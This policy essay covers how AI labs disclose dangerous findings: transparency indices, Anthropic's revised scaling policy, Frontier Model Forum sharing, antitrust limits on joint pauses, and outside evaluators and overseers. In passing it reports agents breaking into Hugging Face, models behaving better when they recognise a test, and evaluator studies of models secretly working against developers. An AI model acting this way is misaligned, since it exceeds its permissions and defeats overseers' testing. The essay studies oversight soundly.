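The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of that drop may come from the test, because the team changed the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that several of them became harder to meet. The companies scored also changed. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

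All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Publicity may therefore lead companies to disclose a minimum and not much more. The index also can't show whether a company would report a finding like the hospital attack, since a lab could describe its training data in detail and still withhold a test result.

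In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside experts gave three of nine companies grades between B- and B+ for information sharing, and the other six D+ or lower. Labs could improve a good deal by adopting practices their peers already use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* estimates that a company that adopted all the leading ones would score 54%, three times the median. But a better framework on paper doesn't guarantee better conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because there is little public information and no standard external audit.

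### How Anthropic rewrote its own rule

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

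Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It said its tests couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time they finished. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels. It cited a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

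GovAI identifies a collective action problem as the main justification. The danger depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down.

These are serious reasons, and a government would also struggle to enforce a threshold that nobody can measure. But Anthropic made the decision itself and had a financial interest in the outcome. An employee's personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always been free to revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might remove key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The post acknowledges that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise.

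Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report, with some redactions, every three to six months. In certain circumstances outside experts must review the report, but Anthropic appoints them, and its models at the time didn't yet require a review. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees this as replacing hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to the company. He would still rather Anthropic drop its commitments openly than break them quietly.

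One goal in Anthropic's roadmap was an internal method that found at least as many serious weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons safeguards as all the participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This may be a real achievement, but the company set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself. Outside participants would be well placed to dispute the grade, but they generally need Anthropic's consent to publish their findings.

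### Whether rivals follow

A lab can't give its rivals orders, but it can set an example. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, explains how he thinks this "Race to the Top" works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

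Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he admits that although the example works best when it comes from the leading lab, a lab that stays in the lead also speeds up the field. Labs might also follow a bad example as easily as a good one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. That doesn't prove that any of them copied another, since all four face the same competition.

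Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Amodei said no particular danger had prompted the six-week delay, and the company planned to use the time to move technical staff to safety and security work.

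Anthropic didn't need a new law or a rival's agreement to pause its model releases, and it can resume them just as freely. It had first sold shares to the public only 11 days earlier, so it now has investors who may object to a long pause. Its competitors can keep releasing models during the pause, and Amodei is asking for legislation that would apply to them too.

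## What does a coalition of labs add, and where does it stop?

When a lab acts alone, its rivals learn nothing from the tests it keeps to itself, and they can release whatever it holds back. A coalition can help with the first problem. Since March 2025, six large AI companies have had an agreement to warn one another about dangerous flaws and abilities. A coalition would find it much harder to enforce a restriction rule, under which no member publishes a certain method or releases a certain kind of model. US antitrust law may forbid such a rule, and it wouldn't bind labs outside the coalition.

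### What the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed

The six companies are the members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's executive director named them in testimony to a US House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The list does not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary, stays among members and covers three categories:

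- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

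The hospital finding belongs in the third category because the model can write a working attack. The flaw in the hospital software doesn't clearly belong in any of them, since the first category covers flaws in AI models. The Forum could therefore help rival labs test their own models, but the software's maker would have to learn about the flaw another way.

The Forum has disclosed little about how a warning gets from one lab to another. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse, the Forum helped notify researchers in similar jobs at other members. That suggests warnings go from one lab's specialists to another's, with the Forum putting them in touch. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also found very few public details. Outsiders don't know how soon a lab should send a warning, whether the Forum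 removes the sending lab's name, or how many people at each company can read the warning.

The Forum has announced no penalty for a member that shares nothing. Kolt and colleagues proposed that members must contribute information to receive it, but the Forum hasn't said whether it requires this. A member that made the hospital finding could apparently withhold it and still read everyone else's warnings. The Forum runs a channel for sharing information, but nothing it has published shows that it enforces a disclosure rule.

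### What the agreement has produced

Eleven months after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported success. Outsiders can check only part of what the Forum and its director have claimed.

| Claim | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- |
| Every member signed the agreement | The Forum names its members, so any of them could contradict it |
| Members have shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks | The Forum gives no number of reports, senders or recipients |
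| The sharing has helped members make their models safer | The Forum names no safeguard that a lab changed and no release that a lab delayed |
| The exchange is confidential and complies with antitrust law | The Forum describes its procedures only in general terms |
| The Forum has allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations | Outsiders can look for the grants and the published results |

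The update gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether two labs sent nearly all the warnings while the other four mostly just read them. The Forum could publish the yearly number of reports in each category, and the typical delay before other members received them, without helping an attacker.

In his testimony, Meserole urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels and not to build new ones. He argued that this would be faster, because people in those channels already trust one another. That is plausible, but the Forum runs one of the existing channels. (It has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole said he would not advocate specific measures.)

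The best-confirmed example of sharing concerns adversarial distillation, a form of model copying in which someone trains a model on the answers of a more powerful one, against its owner's terms of service. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect it. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

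Meserole presents distillation as a safety problem because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. It is also a commercial problem, and US officials estimated that it costs American labs billions of dollars in annual profit, according to an anonymous source in the same report. A lab that reports a copying attempt helps stop a common competitor and admits little about its own conduct. Few kinds of information are easier to share, so members' willingness to report copying is weak evidence that they would also share an embarrassing test result.

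The Forum said in February 2026 that it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In June, Meserole still mentioned only members as parties to the agreement. If a jailbreak works on both a member's model and SpaceXAI's, nothing requires the member to tell SpaceXAI.

More recently, the Forum has worked on the problem of labs grading the severity of their own flaws. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, based on what they let an attacker do, their scope and how easy they are to use. Security teams already rate software flaws on a similar scale. A common scale would make it harder for a lab to play down a jailbreak, especially if someone outside the lab assigned the score.

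### Which conversations antitrust law restricts

Antitrust law exists to keep companies competing on price, quality and innovation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal in itself, whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

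Felstead thinks most cooperation on safety between labs would probably be legal under antitrust law's rule of reason, but that the risk rises sharply when labs discuss what they will sell and when.

| What the labs do | Risk | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange jailbreaks or incident reports | Low | The information is technical and need not reveal business plans |
| Test one another's unreleased models | Higher | A rival may learn what is coming and when |
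| Exchange release dates or planned prices | High | Each lab can adjust its plans to the others' without any formal agreement |
| Agree to pause training or delay a release | High | A court may see a restriction of output |
| Agree on a minimum price for safer models, to pay for safety research | Very high | This is price fixing, even with a good motive |

In the hospital case, the lab could tell its rivals what the model did and give them the test. It should leave out that it had planned to release the model in March. Even then, competitors learn from a warning about an unreleased model that a more capable one exists.

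Joint pauses are the hardest case. Felstead examines a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. None of them publishes related research until they have investigated the danger and put safeguards in place. The legal risk depends on how the labs set up the scheme:

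- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
- If the labs sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable.
- If each lab signs separately with the same auditor, one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work. The labs could argue for the rule of reason if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion.
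- If a law requires the pause, labs that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

A European case shows why officials are wary when companies use safety to justify working together. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* describes how several carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI labs could similarly agree to do no more than a shared safety standard requires.

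### What would make cooperation safer for the labs

US agencies used to define "safety zones", kinds of cooperation that they would normally not challenge. In 2023 they withdrew health-care guidance that included safety zones for exchanging information, which other industries had also used as a reference. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead doubts that the safety zones in the general guidelines would have helped frontier labs much. One applied only if the companies' combined market share was 20% or less, and another, for research, applied only if at least three independent efforts could serve as close substitutes.

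The agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information is more useful. In it, the agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* presents the statement as a good model for sharing information about flaws and threats between AI labs, but not necessarily for coordinating release dates or the pace of development.

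The question became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down together. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says AI companies sought a broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

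Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, since both could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request a ruse.

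OpenAI didn't think it needed a waiver for safety talks. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Stanley Woodward, who oversaw antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, offered to meet any frontier lab that had concerns. Five days after Amodei's essay, Woodward said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He also said the government was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI.

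A lab that wants more certainty could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The lab would describe its plan, and the department could reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue or that it won't state its intentions. Felstead suspects that labs have avoided asking because they fear the last reply. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention and doesn't stop anyone else from suing.

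Private lawsuits are a risk for a coalition of labs. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the subscribers allege an unlawful agreement to slow AI development and cite the executives' public support for slowing it. The subscribers acknowledge that AI may be dangerous. The case could fail, since agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing on a production plan, but the labs would still have to pay for their defence.

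Only Congress can provide firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees the rule of reason for joint research contracts, and it limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount, for companies that notify the government. Joint tests for dangerous abilities would probably qualify, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell. Felstead suggests an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also finds only partial protection in existing law.

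Congress could instead copy a 2015 law that exempts the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an equivalent exemption for sharing information and assistance on frontier-model risks. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to copy their models.

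The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts in November whether labs need special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One argued that a Supreme Court precedent may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. The Justice Department issued AI guidance on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a memo on how companies should use AI and comply with existing laws, rather than on coordination between labs.

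A lab can therefore reasonably cite antitrust law when it refuses to join a private agreement on release dates, but not when it withholds details of a jailbreak from a rival.

### A review board run by several labs

A coalition could enforce a restriction rule through a shared version of the review board that Wasil and colleagues designed for a single lab. Suppose a researcher at one lab wants to publish a method that would make models better at writing attacks. The lab sends the board a summary without the key details. If the board sees a danger, a few reviewers read the full paper in a secure room and vote. A lab that publishes against the vote loses access to the coalition's warnings for a year.

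Reviewers from rival labs would see valuable research early and could block it for commercial reasons. Independent reviewers would reduce both problems, although the coalition would still pay them. The board would also face less legal risk if it judged only papers on attack methods. If it told members when they could release a product, the arrangement would look like an agreement to restrict output.

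Even a perfect board has no power over a capable lab that doesn't join. In the earlier example of five labs that each misjudge a harmful method 10% of the time, a majority vote cut the chance of publication from 41% to 0.9%. If one lab stays out and the other four publish only if three of them agree, the four publish the method 0.4% of the time, but the outsider still publishes it 10% of the time, so the overall chance is about 10%.

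That is a large improvement on 41%, but it applies to a single method. Over ten such methods, the chance that at least one gets out is 66%, compared with 8% if all five labs had joined. The lab that stays out is also likely to be less cautious than the others. If it misjudges 30% of the time, the chance that each method gets out rises to about 30%.

The outsider can also win customers while the members wait, which gives each member a reason to leave. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its own pledge to pause. An outsider weakens a disclosure rule less than it weakens a pause, because if one of six labs stays out of a warning system, the other five can still warn one another.

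### How much pressure members can apply

A coalition's main sanction is expulsion, which works worst against the lab whose warnings matter most. Suppose the leading lab shares 20 useful warnings a year with the other members, and five smaller labs share one each. If the coalition expels the leader for hiding a finding, the leader loses five warnings a year but each remaining lab loses 20, so the smaller labs would probably find a reason to forgive the leader.

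A coalition could discourage misconduct by collecting a deposit from each member or publicly announcing violations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may go further. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they plan to create a standards body without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares the planned body to FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation.

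Coalitions have a clearer advantage in expertise. A specialist at a rival lab can understand a new jailbreak immediately and try it on another model the same day. Rivals can also find what a lab has missed or hidden. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Such tests raise the chance of catching a lab that stays silent, though Felstead notes that the two companies tested only publicly released models. Those tests would not have caught the hospital finding, which concerned an unreleased model.

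Trust helps too, because researchers may tell a colleague something uncertain that they wouldn't put in a report to a regulator. But this candour depends on keeping the group small, which gives its members an unfair advantage. They learn about attacks before smaller developers do, and those developers' customers remain exposed for longer. Admitting more labs would reduce this unfairness but increase the number of people who could leak.

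In theory, a coalition can also work across borders, where a national regulator can't. A Chinese lab could join by signing a contract. But all six Forum members are American, so for now the Forum reaches fewer of the world's capable labs than its well-known names might suggest. The members' best-confirmed cooperation is against Chinese companies that copy their models. Export-control law may also limit what they can share, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on this.

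The people at risk have even less access than labs outside the Forum. The Forum's members fund it, and they decide what to share and whether to publish any record of what they shared. The hospitals in the example would have no seat in the Forum and no way to find out how long its members had known about the attack.

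## What can an outside overseer do that a lab cannot?

An outside overseer can compare what a lab reported with what the lab knew. The lab's managers have little reason to make that comparison, and coalition members see only what other members send them.

People have proposed outside overseers for three jobs. A clearinghouse would pass the warning about the hospital software to people who can fix the flaw. An evaluator working inside the lab might find the test if managers had hidden it. A self-regulatory organisation could write the rule requiring a report and fine the lab for breaking it. So far only evaluators have started work at the labs, on terms the labs agreed to.

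### Where a warning would go

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, designed a clearinghouse after interviewing 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks and universities. They adapted coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the procedure for reporting software flaws, to dangerous abilities in AI models. A report would pass through three sets of hands:

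- A finder discovers the ability. This could be the lab, an evaluator it hired, a government tester or an independent researcher.
- A coordinator acts as the clearinghouse.
- Defenders act on it. They include government agencies, other labs, companies that rent out computing power and, for biological threats, companies that make DNA to order.

The paper's worked example is close to the hospital case. Partway through training, a lab finds that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The lab tells the coordinator, who tells CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA checks the test result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the lab tightens its own security. Federal agencies and the lab then use the model to find flaws in several industries so that the owners can fix them. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but the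 country's attacks achieve very little.

This scenario is optimistic because it assumes that the lab reports immediately, CISA has people who can check the result, and the owners install the fixes within a year. The plan also works only while attackers either don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want the coordinator to collect only what it needs to sort reports. In the hospital case, it would need to know which software the model attacked and how reliably the attack worked, but not the attack code.

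A single coordinator helps people who discover a danger but don't know whom to tell. Labs could still call an agency they already know. The coordinator would also track dangers that no agency is responsible for, such as a model that can copy itself to other computers.

Labs might report everything to avoid blame for staying silent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a shared scale like the one CISA uses to sort software flaws by the response they need, with labels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". The hospital finding would presumably fall under "Act".

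### Why the memo chose a government bureau

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a coordinator with technical expertise, good contacts, impartiality and very strong security. They considered four US government offices and concluded that none was the obvious choice. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter memo from the same month, picked the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls.

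The bureau already received reports on dangerous abilities from AI companies under a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Its export-control work had given it expertise in AI and computer hardware, and it knew the companies that supply computing power. Among the alternatives, the US AI Safety Institute understood the models well and wasn't part of a regulator, so labs might have spoken to it more freely. CISA had experience running an exchange for information about cyber threats. The Energy Department had classified facilities for testing, but its AI office was small.

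Kraprayoon and colleagues knew that a court or a new president could end the reporting requirement, and that the bureau passed little of what it received to other agencies. They wanted Congress to write the requirement into law and pay for the coordinator. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the main reason for choosing this bureau over the others.

The proposed office would cost about $8 million a year, including $6 million for 15 staff, and handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle about 67. That leaves enough time to sort and forward reports but hardly enough to repeat the tests behind them, so the agencies receiving the reports would have to check them.

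If the government didn't create the office, a research organisation such as MITRE or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute could do the job. Kraprayoon and colleagues add that the organisation might need protection from antitrust lawsuits if it passed information between labs. Either kind of coordinator would depend on someone sending the report. If the lab's managers kept the hospital finding to themselves, the coordinator would have no reason to suspect it existed.

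### What an evaluator needs to see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises three objections to this approach. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The danger also depends on how closely the company watches its models, which a test of the model can't show. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. These objections are sound, though Apollo tests models for labs and stands to gain work from the deeper access it recommends.

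To find out whether a lab has hidden a result, an evaluator also needs to read the lab's test logs and internal messages and talk to its staff. An evaluator with only the finished model could repeat the hospital test and get the same result, but that would not show that the lab had run the test months earlier and told nobody.

Suppose a lab produces 50,000 test records in four months. Six evaluators who each read ten a day would read 4,800 in 80 working days. If they chose records at random, they would have about a 10% chance of reading the hospital record. Searching for keywords could improve their chances, but an employee who told them to look at the security tests from March would help much more.

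### What followed the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that included a voluntary promise to use independent auditors or evaluators.

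Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giemployee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can instead examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions. This sensibly combines a restriction rule with a disclosure rule, although readers have to trust the evaluator about evidence they can't see.

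OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on their own announcements and on press reports about the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access and publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to; two public reports |
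| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and the systems that monitor models | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for a higher score | Six weeks on site; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
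| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | "Deep access"; works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish findings |

The four are studying whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. The programme isn't designed to find tests like the hospital one, in which the model did what a tester asked, though an assessor might come across one by chance.

Critics focused on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams. It also reports that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group,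 says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme and also say it falls short of Altman's pledge (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). That seems fair. No law forced OpenAI to admit anyone, and the four groups are credible. But OpenAI promised employee-level access in September and offered considerably less in November, and the assessors could only accept its terms or stay out.

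The limits on conversation matter most when a company has hidden a finding. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Such an employee who wanted to discuss the hospital test with Apollo would therefore have to reveal themselves to the company that had hidden it.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but frightened staff would be less likely to tell an evaluator about March's tests.

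### Who pays and who may publish

An auditor who depends on a lab for money may hesitate to criticise it. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but a harsh report would still matter to the people who manage that account.

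Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work. The lab would not be paying its evaluator, but it would still control access and might not invite back one that embarrassed it. The non-profits could also hire only as many staff as their donors would fund. It might be better for all labs to pay into a common fund and for an independent body to choose who evaluates which lab, so that no lab could reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

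Overseers also differ in what they are allowed to publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. An arrangement like this persuades cautious companies to take part, but it also lets them remove facts the public might want.

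Apollo Research negotiated stronger rights with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the omissions weaken its report. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

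Suppose an approved employee mentions the hospital test, OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't find the log. Apollo could state in its report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. A careful reader could infer that information was missing, but the hospitals would learn nothing useful. A public report is a poor way to warn them in any case, because it comes out late and attackers can read it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes and for responsible disclosure. For findings like this one, the contract should also name whom an evaluator may warn privately and set a deadline measured in days.

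### A body that can fine its members

A self-regulatory organisation would have powers that invited evaluators lack. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokerages must join to trade securities. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), Thomas, a Harvard law student, proposes that Congress create a supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's self-regulatory organisation. Congress would also make membership of the forum compulsory for the largest developers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a looser plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026.

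| | FINRA | Thomas's proposal | Hassabis's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | More than 3,000 brokerages | Perhaps a dozen large AI developers | Labs whose models reach set scores on benchmarks |
| Board | Majority independent of the industry | One seat for each member, plus independent directors | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives |
| Funding | Industry fees, with a budget of $1.3 billion | Fees from labs | Mostly from industry |
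| Supervision | The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals | A new agency has the final say on rules and penalties | Federal oversight |
| Sanctions | Fines, repayment to customers, suspension or a permanent ban | Fines, suspension of a model or, in extreme cases, a ban on operating | None at first; later, labs couldn't release a model in the US unless it passed |

One of the main attractions of an outside overseer is that it can change its rules quickly. FINRA can put a minor rule change into effect as soon as it publishes the change, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. Thomas would let an AI body update its tests the same way, while larger changes would go through public comment and take a few months. The government would keep the final say, partly because US constitutional law limits how much public power Congress can give a private body.

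In Thomas's example, a lab whose model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk must submit the results of further tests before release. If it releases the model without doing so, the organisation can suspend the model and fine the lab. A similar rule could cover the hospital finding by requiring a lab to report within a day whenever its model wrote a working attack on critical infrastructure, whether or not it planned to release the model. Examiners could demand the test logs and fine the lab for anything it had left out. Detection would then be more likely and the penalty serious, which together were enough to make the lab report in the earlier numerical example.

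Compulsory membership would also bind an American lab that would otherwise stay out of a coalition and publish what the others withhold. It would not bind a lab that operates only abroad.

### What Hassabis proposed

Under Hassabis's plan, labs would at first voluntarily share new models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for cyber and biological dangers, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter. In time it would write tests that labs couldn't see in advance, so they couldn't train their models to pass. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among labs if the danger became serious enough.

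Demis Hassabis hopes the global AI watchdog he proposed, which the U.S. would lead, will be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. The agreement that companies signed at the White House in September was voluntary.

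The plan is better suited to controlling releases than to finding hidden information, because the review begins when a lab wants to release a model. If the lab in the hospital case shelved its model or used it only internally, it would have nothing to submit. Even if it did submit the model, the review might begin months after the test, and someone else could have found the flaw by then. Apollo's objections to testing only the finished model also apply here. Hassabis could fix much of this by requiring labs to report dangerous test results when they get them.

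Other lab leaders favour different kinds of overseer. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that Amodei wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release much as the aviation regulator can ground a plane. Altman prefers a US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that foreign developers would have little reason to submit to Hassabis's body except to sell in the United States, and that China has called for a global organisation open to all countries.

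### Would the labs control their own overseer?

An industry-funded body may serve the industry, a problem known as regulatory capture. Large labs could write rules that only they can afford to follow. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff for a complicated approval process, while a start-up would have to hire them. Large labs could also agree not to scrutinize one another too closely.

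Thomas replies that building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance adds little. He also argues that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that public rule-making would at least let others see and contest that influence. His point about cost is fairly convincing for start-ups as long as the rules apply only to the most capable models, as Hassabis also proposes. It is less convincing on the risk that established labs would go easy on one another. Most of the directors on FINRA's board are independent. To match that, a board with a seat for each of 12 labs would need at least 13 independent directors, and Thomas doesn't specify a number.

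FINRA's history gives some reassurance, but its reforms came after investors had lost money. The SEC required more diverse boards, including seats for the public, after a price-fixing scandal in 1994, and FINRA set up a whistleblower office after Bernie Madoff's fraud. Thomas presents these reforms as lessons that an AI body could adopt from the start. Because AI disasters may be irreversible, as he argues elsewhere in the article, an AI body would need its whistleblower office and independent majority on the day it opened.

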